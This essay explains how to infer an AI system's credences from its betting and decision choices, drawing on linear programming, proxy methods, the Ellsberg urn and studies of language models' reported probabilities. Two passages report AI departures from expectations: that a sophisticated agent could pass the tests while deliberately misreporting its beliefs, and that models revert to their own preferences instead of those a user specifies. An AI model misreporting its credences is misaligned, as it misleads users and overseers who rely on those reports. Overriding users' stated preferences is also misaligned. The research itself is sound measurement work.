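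Every linear program has a companion called its dual, which here amounts to combining bets the system has accepted. Selling a ticket on "1 or 2" at $0.70 is the same as buying a ticket on state 3 at $0.30, because either way the system gains $0.70 in state 3 and loses $0.30 otherwise. The system would also swap a ticket on state 3 for one on state 2. Together, these choices amount to buying a ticket on state 2 at $0.30, so p₂ is at least 0.3. The interpreter can therefore predict that the system will take that bet without having offered it.

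As with the urn of blue and yellow marbles, the intervals alone lose information. The function (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) fits every interval and adds up to 1, but it makes state 3 more likely than state 2, which contradicts the system's third choice. The functions that fit the intervals form a four-sided region with 1.5 times the area of the triangle. This difference affects predictions. Under the triangle, swapping a ticket on state 3 for one on state 2 has an expected gain between $0 and $0.20, so the system should never object, whereas the intervals also allow an expected loss of up to $0.10.

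### Choosing the next question

Some questions would not narrow down these credences. Every function in the triangle gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 or less, so a system that answers consistently will sell a ticket on state 1 at $0.50, and asking about that sale can only test consistency. A useful question has a break-even line that runs through the triangle, so that each answer removes part of it.

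A ticket on state 2 at $0.40 is a good choice because the line p₂ = 0.4 runs from the corner (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the middle of the opposite side, cutting the triangle's area in half. If the system buys, the remaining triangle has corners (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). If it sells, the corners are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). A ticket on state 1 at $0.30 would remove three quarters of the triangle if the system bought and only one quarter if it sold.

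| State | Before | If it buys state 2 at $0.40 | If it sells state 2 at $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.3–0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3–0.4 |

The interval for state 3 stays the same either way, so halving the area is the wrong goal for an interpreter who cares only about that state. Offering a ticket on state 3 at $0.35 would halve that interval whether the system buys or sells. If the system declines to do either, the interpreter must decide what the refusal means before adding either inequality.

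For a single proposition, ten well-chosen prices are enough to narrow the interval containing the system's credence to a width of about 0.001, as long as the system always takes one side of the bet. Preferences over richer sets of options take more choices to pin down, but *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert 2019) gives conditions under which the preferences that fit a growing number of two-way choices converge on the agent's true preference. The result applies to an interpreter who sees at most one option chosen from each pair. According to *Preference Identification* (2018), nothing can be inferred from a choice the agent did not make, so such data never reveal indifference. The convergence result also assumes that the agent has a single underlying preference, which is in doubt for a system that may have imprecise credences.

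### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose the system's fourth choice is to sell a ticket on state 2 at $0.25. This implies that p₂ is at most 0.25, but the earlier choices imply that it is at least 0.3. No probability function satisfies all four inequalities, so the identified set is empty.

The interpreter can respond by letting every inequality fail by a small margin and using a linear program to find the smallest margin that makes the answers compatible. Here it is one sixtieth, or about 1.7 cents. At that margin, only one probability function remains, roughly (0.450, 0.267, 0.283). Reporting this as the system's precise credal state would be a mistake, because the precision comes only from allowing the least possible error. If the interpreter thinks the system could easily misjudge a ticket by 5 cents, the intervals become 0.35–0.55 for state 1, 0.20–0.30 for state 2 and 0.25–0.35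 for state 3. The bounds therefore depend heavily on a separate assumption about how much error to allow.

Repeating each question helps the interpreter estimate the size of the error. If noise is equally likely to push the system either way, a system that buys at $0.20 in more than half of its attempts has a credence of at least 0.2. But 55 purchases in 100 attempts are weak evidence, because the standard error is about 5 percentage points. An interpreter who wants safe bounds should leave out an inequality based on evidence this weak. Inequalities can only remove functions from the set, so if a wrong one removes the function that describes the system, later answers cannot restore it.

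Another approach treats the variation as real. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) assumes that choices come from an unknown distribution over preference rankings, and uses linear programs to bound how often people would choose an option from a menu they have not seen. Suppose a model picks A over B in 80% of attempts and B over C in 70%. If each answer follows some ranking of all three options, the model must rank A above B and B above C at least 50% of the time, so it must pick A over C at least that often, and could do so every time. An interpreter needs further assumptions to turn these bounds on choice frequencies into bounds on credences.

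### When a dollar is worth more in one state

All of this assumes that the interpreter knows the utilities. If the interpreter knows the probabilities but not the utilities, linear programming can check whether any assignment of utilities to prizes fits a given ranking of lotteries, as *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) does. Suppose the best prize has utility 1 and the worst 0. An agent that prefers a middle prize to a 50% chance of the best must give the middle prize a utility above 0.5. If the same agent prefers a 25% chance of the best prize to a 50% chance of the middle one, that utility must also be below 0.5, so no assignment fits this ranking.

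When the interpreter knows neither the system's probabilities nor its utilities, each inequality contains products of the two and is no longer linear. Treating each product as a single unknown makes the inequality linear again, but a product of 0.2 could come from a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 1, or from a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 0.5.

The problem is worst when utility is state-dependent, meaning that the same prize can be worth more in one state than in another. Suppose an agent is indifferent to an even-odds bet that wins $1 if R is true and loses $1 if R is false. If a dollar is worth the same either way, the agent's credence in R is 1/2. If a dollar is worth twice as much when R is true, the credence is 1/3, because a 1/3 chance of winning something worth 2 balances a 2/3 chance of losing something worth 1. In general, if the agent switches from buying to selling the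 R ticket at price *x*, and a dollar is worth *w* times as much when R is true, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (1/*w*) · *x* / (1 − *x*).

With no limit on *w*, any credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits any switching price. The theorems in the previous section rule this out by assuming that prizes have the same value in every state. Tsakas (2023) notes in *Belief identification by proxy* that Savage knew of the difficulty and wrote to Aumann, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

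An interpreter who can limit *w* still gets useful bounds. If utility is state-independent, the hypothetical language model's identified set for R runs from 0.30 to 0.60. If a dollar could be worth from half to twice as much when R is true as when it is false, the set runs from about 0.18 to 0.75. Asking about more prices would not remove this extra width.

A payoff in a prompt may not have the same value to a language model in every state. If R is the proposition that a patient will die, for example, training might have made a model less likely to take a bet that pays out if R is true, whatever probability it gives R.

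Tsakas illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may or may not recover. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he remains paralyzed. If money has the same value to her in both states, her credence that he will recover is 0.90. But she may value money far more if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, her credence that he will recover is only 0.10.

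Scoring rules, which pay people more for accurate forecasts, don't solve the problem. In Tsakas (2022), *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, the same woman faces a scoring rule that would lead people with state-independent utility to report their true credences. Her real credence is 0.10, but she does best by reporting 0.90, because she gains more from accuracy in the state where she values money more. Telling a language model that a scoring rule will grade its answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer is its credence.

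None of this matters for predicting the woman's bets on her husband's recovery, since every combination of credence and utility that fits her choices predicts the same bets. It does matter to her husband's employer, who wants to use her credence as an estimate of the husband's chance of recovery. People often consult AI systems for the same reason. A doctor who asks a model how likely a disease is wants a probability, not a forecast of how the model would bet.

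### Tsakas's proxy method

Tsakas infers the woman's credence by asking about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose her husband has joined a trial in which patients get either a new drug or a placebo, with equal probability. The interpreter asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralyzed. Whether she wins or loses a bet on the first question, he has recovered. Money is therefore worth the same to her either way, so its extra value cancels out and an ordinary method of eliciting credences works.

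Suppose she answers 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't. Let *q* be her credence that he will recover, before she learns which treatment he got. Her overall credence that he got the drug must be 0.50, so

0.80*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) = 0.50,

which gives *q* = 0.25. She therefore gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to his recovering on the placebo. The placebo has a probability of 0.50, so her credence that he will recover if he got the placebo is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. A placebo tells her nothing new about his health, so this is also the credence she had before she heard about the trial.

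The method needs four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she must not care which treatment he got.
- Some outcome of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original credence unchanged.
- She must accept the announced 50% chance.
- Her two answers must differ, because otherwise every value of *q* solves the equation.

With more than two states, the last condition requires that no state's answers be a weighted combination of the others'. An analyst can use choices to test this condition if the first one holds, but not to confirm the other three. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which also replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend.

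Instead of a clinical trial, the interpreter could use a method Tsakas suggests and tell the agent, in a prompt, about a prediction that came either from an expert or from a computer program that gives random answers, with known probabilities. The interpreter could then ask how likely it is that the expert made the prediction, first assuming that R is true and then assuming that it is false.

But the calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the interpreter knows only that one of the woman's answers is between 0.75 and 0.85 and the other is between 0.35 and 0.45, her credence that her husband will recover without the drug could be anything from about 0.04 to 0.19. So even a good proxy may give only an interval when the answers are noisy.

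A less demanding method finds only the direction of the error. In Tsakas (2021), *Identification of misreported beliefs*, the interpreter first elicits a Democrat's credence that the Democratic candidate will win, using a scoring rule whose reward is a chance of winning a fixed prize. The interpreter then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign or neither, and the second gives just one of the two. Because the donation makes a Democratic victory more likely, someone who values the prize more after a victory will prefer to get both together, and will also have reported too high a credence. Choosing the first toss therefore shows that the report was too high, choosing the second shows that it was too low, and indifference shows that it was accurate. If the report was 0.70, a preference for the first toss adds the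 inequality *p* < 0.70 without any assumption about how much more the prize is worth after a victory.

### Testing reported credences without knowing the utilities

An interpreter can also ask a model for its probability directly and then check the report against the model's choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this without assuming particular utilities. The method checks whether any near-rational agent could hold the reported probabilities as its real credences and still choose as the model does. A near-rational agent picks each action with some probability, and it sets these probabilities to maximize expected utility minus a penalty, such as one for departing from a default policy. With some penalties, the agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one.

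The agent's utilities may depend on the action and the state but not on the prompt. Without this restriction, an interpreter could explain any behavior by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the model did in response to each prompt. Smolin and Wilder had to impose restrictions for a similar reason, since one number can encode any behavior if the functions linking a model's hidden degree of belief to its answers are flexible enough.

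Yamin and colleagues derive two conditions. One, sufficiency, requires the reported probability to contain all the information about the state that affects the model's choices. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for many patients but diagnoses it in only some of them, and those patients have the disease more often than the others. Its diagnoses then contain information that its reports leave out. The condition also holds for agents that are loss-averse or distort probabilities, so an interpreter cannot explain a failure by the model's attitude to risk.

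The other condition is that choices must move in the right direction as the reported probability rises. With two actions, this means that the model diagnoses the disease more often when it reports a higher risk. With more actions, let *d* be an action's utility when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. The average *d* of the chosen actions must not fall as the reported probability rises. The interpreter doesn't know *d*, so Yamin and colleagues use a linear program to search for values that satisfy the condition.

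They prove that, apart from a technical point about the penalty, both conditions hold if and only if some near-rational agent with the reported credences could have produced the data. An interpreter who assumes nothing about utilities therefore can't test anything beyond these two conditions using reports, choices and outcomes.

The experiments used four diagnostic tasks. Two drew on real records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes or prediabetes. The other two used probability models built by an expert in pediatric medicine, one for whether a child had a fever and one for whether a crying infant had colic. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They sampled 200 cases for each task and repeated each question five times. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that a reported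 number could not influence the decision. The AI system could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, and the analysis treated deferral as an action with its own penalty.

All sixteen combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency, and recalibrating the reported probabilities did not help. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition first from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the decision. It also gives the typical variation when a model answered the same probability question repeatedly, and the typical difference when the prompt mentioned a scoring rule.

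| Model | Error reduction from adding the decision | Variation on repeating the question | Difference when the prompt mentions a scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, but the results differ widely between tasks. On the heart disease task, adding the decision reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek R1. The average reductions for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are also uncertain enough to be compatible with no reduction. All of these models date from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

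The models did better on the second condition. In nine of the sixteen combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the reported probability rose. Six more were compatible with the condition but showed no clear movement, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated it. Results were weakest on diabetes, where no model showed clear movement.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the reported probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model reports that 40% of a group smoke, and gives smokers a 50% risk and nonsmokers a 25% risk, it should give the whole group a risk of 35%. The models usually missed such totals by much more than a statistical model trained on the data did, and no model was consistently best. This is a problem for the proxy method, which relies on the same rule to calculate *q*.

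Passing both tests would show only that, on the cases tested, the model's behavior is indistinguishable from that of some rational agent with the credences it reports. Yamin and colleagues say this is closer to failing to disprove the report than to confirming it, and that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. A system that gave every patient the same diagnosis would also satisfy both conditions in their weak form, whatever probabilities it reported, because a choice that never changes contains no information and never moves in the wrong direction. The tests are therefore informative only when the model's choices vary.

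Failing the sufficiency test doesn't show that a model's credences are imprecise, either. A model with a representor might fail because its choices depend on the whole set while its report is a single number, but a model with one exact credence would also fail if it reported that credence inaccurately.

### Putting the utilities in the prompt

Other researchers remove the uncertainty about utilities by telling the model which ones to use. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of past cases and asked whether to assign a positive label to a new one. The prompt gave the costs of a false positive and a false negative, which always added up to 10. If *p* is the probability that the new case is positive, assigning the positive label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the false-positive cost, and withholding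 it has an expected cost of *p* times the false-negative cost. With a false-positive cost of 3 and a false-negative cost of 7, the positive label is the better choice when *p* is above 0.3. Sun and colleagues varied the costs to produce nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

The nine decisions bound the model's credence the way prices do. If a model assigns the positive label at every threshold up to 0.4 and withholds it from 0.5 upward, its credence is between 0.4 and 0.5. Nine consistent decisions can't narrow the interval further.

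Because the tables also determined the correct probability, Sun and colleagues could divide the extra cost of a bad decision into two parts. Belief loss is the extra cost of acting on the reported probability instead of the correct one. The optimization residual is the extra cost of the model's actual decision compared with the decision its report implies. Suppose the correct probability is 0.35, the model reports 0.25, wrongly assigning the label costs 3, and wrongly withholding it costs 7. The report implies withholding the label, but at the correct probability, withholding has an expected cost of 2.45 and assigning has one of 1.95. If the model assigns the label anyway, its belief loss is 0.50 and its residual is −0.50. A negative residual suggests that the model acted on a different credence from the one it reported.

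When the tables had at most one feature per case, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and several other models with reasoning turned on made no errors at any threshold. With three or five features, some of these models made errors, mostly through belief loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even on the simplest tables. To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities directly, so that it only had to apply the costs. It chose the action those probabilities implied in only 87.0% to 89.9% of cases. An interpreter who turned all its decisions into inequalities would get more than one in ten wrong. If the errors were independent, only about a third of cases would have nine correct decisions.

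Training can also change a model's choices without a matching change in the probabilities it reports. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with different rewards. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the reported probabilities, but it improved decisions made in a separate conversation much less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the reported probabilities. If a model is trained only on decisions, the bounds an interpreter derives from its choices may therefore exclude the probability it reports, even if both are stable.

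A prompt can state a utility function, but the model may not adopt it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), a follow-up by Yamin and others, estimates a model's utilities from its reported probabilities and its decisions. According to Sun and colleagues, the study found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of faithfully adopting those a user specifies.

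The bounds are weaker if the model may not weigh errors as the prompt states. Suppose the prompt gives penalties of 3 for a false positive and 7 for a false negative, so the stated threshold for a positive label is 0.3. If the model treats a false negative as twice as bad as stated, its threshold is 3/17, or about 0.18. If it treats a false negative as half as bad as stated, its threshold is about 0.46. An interpreter who allows for both possibilities can conclude only that the model's credence is at least 0.18 after a positive label, or at most 0.46 after a negative one.

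## What a set of credences says an agent will choose

To predict an agent's choices, an interpreter needs a decision rule as well as a representor. When the representor's members disagree about which option is best, the rule determines which options the agent may choose. Bewley's unanimity rule combined with inertia is one of several proposals. The choice of rule matters because the same behavior can suggest a wide representor under one rule and be impossible under another.

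### Four rules and one menu

Most of the debate concerns four rules:

- Under interval dominance, an agent rejects an option if the option's highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative.
- Under maximality, an agent rejects an option if there is one alternative to which every member of the representor gives a higher expected utility. This is the unanimity rule applied to a whole menu.
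- Under E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, an agent may choose an option only if at least one member ranks it top, alone or in a tie. Levi added further tests for choosing among the options that pass.
- Under gamma-maximin, an agent finds the lowest expected utility that any member gives each option, and takes the option for which this figure is highest. Economists call it maxmin expected utility.

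Suppose an agent's representor contains every probability for R from 0.3 to 0.7, and its utility is linear in money. The agent must choose between a ticket that pays $1 if R is true, a ticket that pays $1 if R is false, and $0.45 for certain. Each ticket has an expected value between $0.30 and $0.70, depending on which probability in the representor is used.

| Rule | What the agent may choose | Reason |
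|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | any of the three | no option's lowest value exceeds another's highest |
| Maximality | any of the three | the members disagree about every pair |
| E-admissibility | either ticket | at every probability, one ticket is worth at least $0.50 |
| Gamma-maximin | the $0.45 | each ticket could be worth only $0.30 |

Maximality and E-admissibility differ here because maximality compares options two at a time. The R ticket is worth less than the cash at a probability of 0.3, and the other ticket is worth less than the cash at 0.7, so neither ticket beats the cash under every member, even though every member ranks at least one ticket above it.

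The difference disappears if the agent can toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. The toss gives it a 50% chance of winning whether or not R is true, so it is worth $0.50 under every member of the set. An agent following maximality would then reject the $0.45, and one following gamma-maximin would take the toss. A language model's answers often vary at random, but that is different from choosing to randomize, and it isn't obvious whether a model has that option.

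Interval dominance and maximality can also permit different choices. Suppose a model answers a question with three possible answers and wins $1 if it is right. Its representor has two members.

| Answer | First member | Second member | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40–0.55 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.35–0.42 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.03–0.25 |

Under interval dominance, the model rejects C, because C's highest value of 0.25 is below A's lowest value of 0.40. It may still answer B, whose highest value of 0.42 is above 0.40. But those two figures come from different credence functions in the set. Each function gives A a higher probability than B, so under maximality the model must answer A. An interpreter who keeps only the intervals can't tell that maximality rules out B.

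Maximality allows every option that E-admissibility allows, because if an option ranks top under one member of the set, no other option can rank above it under every member. Interval dominance allows every option that maximality allows. The gamma-maximin choice always passes maximality, but the $0.45 example shows that it can fail E-admissibility.

### What a choice reveals under each rule

For a single bet that the agent can take or leave, the first three rules give the same permissions. Under these rules, an agent offered the R ticket at $0.45 may buy it if some member gives R a probability of at least 0.45, and may decline if some member gives R at most 0.45. An agent that follows gamma-maximin buys only if every member gives R at least 0.45. A purchase shows that the lower probability of R is at least 0.45 if the agent follows gamma-maximin, but only that the upper probability is at least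 0.45 if it follows one of the other rules.

The method of turning choices into inequalities treats each choice as a preference, so each inequality must hold for every member of the representor. But if the agent sometimes picks arbitrarily between incomparable options, its choice shows only that the inequality holds for at least one member. Buying the ticket at $0.45 on Monday and selling it at $0.45 on Tuesday are then compatible, and the choices rule out far fewer representors.

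The rules also differ on refusals. The hypothetical model from the price record declines both to buy and to sell the R ticket at $0.40 and $0.50. Suppose again that its representor runs from 0.30 to 0.60. At $0.50, the worst-case expected loss is $0.20 from buying and $0.10 from selling, while declining loses nothing. Gamma-maximin therefore predicts the refusals. Interval dominance and maximality only permit them, so an interpreter who uses either rule still has to explain why the model declines every time.

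E-admissibility fits the model's recorded choices poorly if the model could choose between buying, selling and declining at the same moment. Declining at $0.50 is best only under a member that assigns R a probability of exactly 0.50, and buying and selling are equally good under that member. If the representor contained only 0.30 and 0.60, E-admissibility would not permit declining at that price.

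No agent with one exact credence and linear utility would take the $0.45 from the first menu, because one of the tickets must be worth at least $0.50. But a risk-averse agent might. If its credence is 0.5 and its utility is the square root of its winnings, the cash has a utility of about 0.67 and each ticket 0.5. The interpreter can rule out this explanation by replacing the cash with a ticket that pays $1 with a known chance of 45%. All the options then pay $1 or nothing, so the agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect its choice. An agent that still picks the 45% ticket is avoiding unknown odds, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn.

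### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg introduced his urn of thirty red marbles and sixty blue or yellow ones in 1961. A person chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV. All four bets offer the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Lowest probability of winning | Highest probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
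| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The popular choices are I and IV, which no single probability function can explain. Gamma-maximin explains them, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. Under the other three rules, a person with the full range of probabilities may choose either bet in each pair, so all four combinations are permitted, including the reverse of the popular one, II and III. Those rules can't explain why people favor the known odds so regularly.

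Gamma-maximin gets this result by violating independence. Bets III and IV add the same prize for yellow to bets I and II, and this addition reverses the choice. The prize for yellow hedges a bet on blue because it makes the unknown proportion irrelevant.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele has observed that this explanation works only if a person's credences are imprecise in themselves. If the person had an exact credence that she merely could not introspect, a single probability function would fit all her choices, but no function fits I and IV. The encyclopedia also gives a rival account by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who think people treat the bet as one that somebody could have rigged. Chen similarly notes in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that in typical experiments someone else does know the unknown odds, so people may be wary of betting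 against the better informed.

People also differ a good deal. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states, only one of which had a known probability, 1/3. A model with a range of probabilities fitted better for 42.9% of participants, and a model with one uniform probability function fitted better for 44.8%. The first model values a portfolio by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Putting all the weight on the worst case gives gamma-maximin, and splitting it equally gives ordinary expected utility. The best-fitting weights on the worst case clustered just above one half, so gamma-maximin greatly exaggerates most people's caution.

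### Language models and unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested for it in several small open models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Each prompt described two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Both paid the same prize, for example $30, if the ball drawn was red, and the model had to choose one urn. Tak and colleagues varied the prize and the wording, and they randomized the order of the options.

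Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The one apparent exception, an Olmo 3 model without reasoning, looked neutral only because it mostly chose by the order in which the options appeared. With reasoning turned on, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 chose almost exactly by expected value when the prompt stated all the odds, so Qwen3 was not generally risk-averse.

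This result is striking, but we can infer very little about credences from it, because the experiment paid only on red. A model with an exact credence of 0.49 in drawing red from the unknown urn should choose the known urn every time. A model with a credence of exactly 0.5 would be indifferent, but because the prompt forced a choice, a slight tendency to break ties toward the known urn would produce the same result.

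A better design would keep the prize fixed and reduce the number of red balls in the known urn until the model switched, then do the same for black. Suppose the model switches when the known urn has 15 winning balls out of 50, whichever color wins. An agent with one exact credence and no other reason to prefer either urn would have two switching points that add up to 50 balls, because its credences in red and black add up to 1. Here the switching points add up to 30. Under gamma-maximin, red and black therefore each have a lower probability of 0.3, so the credences in the representor run from 0.3 to 0.7 for each color.

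Two other studies from 2026 are less directly relevant to the question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve older models sixteen classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, including one on ambiguity, and ten were about beliefs. They compared each answer with the rational answer and the answer most people give.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
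|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These models handled probabilities fairly well but departed from expected utility in ways that humans do. The totals cover several biases, so they are weak evidence about ambiguity in particular.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used Ellsberg-style urns to measure how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility. He says the study is not a test of ambiguity aversion, since its statistical model assumes one probability function. He adds that the method could in principle accommodate gamma-maximin, which gives every option a single value, but not Levi's theory, which leaves some options incomparable. Experimenters may therefore test gamma-maximin more often than E-admissibility, regardless of which describes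 AI systems better.

### Credences, tastes or textbook answers

Even the better urn experiment would leave at least three explanations open. The model might have a representor and choose cautiously. It might have an exact credence of 0.5 and dislike unknown odds, as some people dislike flying even though they don't think it's dangerous. Or it might be repeating a standard answer, since the urn and the popular choices appear in many textbooks.

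An experiment on people shows how to separate the first two. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown mixture. One ball is drawn and put back, then another is drawn, and a bet wins if the two have the same color. If the urn is 60% red, the chance of winning is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and no mixture gives a chance below 0.50. Now offer a second bet with a known chance of 49%. The ambiguous bet is better whatever the mixture, so an agent with any representor must choose it under all four rules. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) tested this kind of choice on 708 Americans, and 55% preferred the known odds, though they were always worse. It concludes that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake. No representor explains that preference, so a language model that made the same choice would be showing a taste or a habit.

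The third explanation is harder to test, but some evidence makes it plausible. Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from expected utility, and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. On questions about those mistakes, this reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%. Reminding a model of the literature can apparently bring out the behavior the literature describes. Zheng (2026) found in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* that irrelevant images with positive associations raised models' choices of a risky asset by 16.8 percentage points while barely changing the probabilities they reported. A phrase like "ratio unspecified" could similarly make a model less likely to choose an option without changing its credences.

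An interpreter could test for this by replacing the phrase with a short record of draws from the second urn. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on gambles whose odds they either read in the prompt or had to infer from past outcomes. Reasoning models behaved much the same either way, but conversational models did not. The study concerned risk, but its method can also be applied to ambiguity. If a model is reacting to the wording, its aversion should disappear as soon as the phrase is removed. If it has a wide representor, its aversion should decrease gradually as the record of draws gets longer. Until someone runs tests like these, the near-unanimous choices that Tak and colleagues found are no better evidence for imprecise credences than for a habit learned in training.

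### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think that no rational agent could have imprecise credences, because no decision rule for them is acceptable. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, supports this with two bets on a proposition H, offered one right after the other. The agent values money linearly, knows in advance that it will be offered both bets, and doesn't change its opinion of H. Suppose its probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8.

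| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5.00 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10.00 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

For an agent with an exact credence *p*, Bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25*p* and Bet B has one of 25*p* − 10. These add up to 5, so the agent accepts at least one bet. An agent whose representor reaches below 0.4 and above 0.6 has no preference between taking and refusing Bet A, or between taking and refusing Bet B. It may therefore refuse both in turn, although accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga finds it absurd to call such an agent perfectly rational.

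A defender of imprecise credences could adopt a stricter rule, such as betting according to the midpoint of the range. Elga replies that this brings back the exactness that imprecise credences were meant to avoid. He imagines a stranger who pulls toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste from a bag. If the evidence is too weak to fix an exact probability that the next object is toothpaste, it is odd that the same evidence should fix the exact price of a bet on it. If the range is 10% to 80% and a ticket pays $100 when the next object is toothpaste, the midpoint rule values the ticket at exactly $45.

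Elga also considers three ways of linking the two choices. First, refusing Bet A might narrow the agent's range for H to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then accepts Bet B. But refusing a bet on H is no evidence about H. Second, refusing Bet A might commit the agent to a plan to accept Bet B. Third, the sequence of two refusals might be irrational even though each refusal is fine. Elga rejects the second and third ideas with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused Bet A, taking or leaving Bet B has the same consequences as if she had never been offered Bet A. Elga concludes that rationality can't require different things of her depending on whether she was offered Bet A first.

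### Replies to Elga

Elga originally listed gamma-maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jake Chandler, as well as Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, showed that a rule for imprecise credences can forbid refusing both, and that Elga accepted the point in an erratum. Gamma-maximin forbids it if the agent looks ahead. If the agent has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5, so it will accept Bet B. If it has refused Bet A, Bet B alone has a possible expected loss of $7.50, so it will refuse Bet B and end up with nothing. Because the agent foresees this, it accepts Bet A.

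This agent also passes the test that Elga applied to Sally. It refuses Bet B both after refusing Bet A and when nobody has offered it Bet A. It accepts Bet B only while holding Bet A, which changes the consequences of accepting Bet B. Chandler presents his reply in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* as a defense of imprecise models in general, but according to the encyclopedia, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that the rule he favors gives counterintuitive results in other decision problems.

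Bradley and Steele prefer to defend the permissive rules. Levi had already accepted that an agent may refuse both bets, since he thought it need not use the same probability function for two different decisions. The encyclopedia adds that Elga's argument proves too much. An agent that cannot compare two kinds of good can also make a series of individually permissible choices that leaves it worse off, yet few people conclude from this that all goods must be comparable.

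This point has some merit, but Elga's premise is hard to give up entirely. The agent knows about both bets beforehand, so it can choose among taking neither, only A, only B, or both. Taking both beats taking neither by $5 under every credence in the set, so all four rules exclude refusing both. The permissive rules allow an agent to refuse both only if it decides on the bets one at a time. The argument is therefore better evidence about how an agent with imprecise credences should plan than about whether it should have them.

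### Reading two refusals by an AI system

How to interpret a system's choices depends heavily on whether it could have planned them together. A language model that refuses Bet A in one conversation and Bet B in another never had the chance to secure the $5. The two refusals rule out a stable exact credence with linear utility. Under any of the four rules, they imply a representor that reaches 0.4 or lower and 0.6 or higher.

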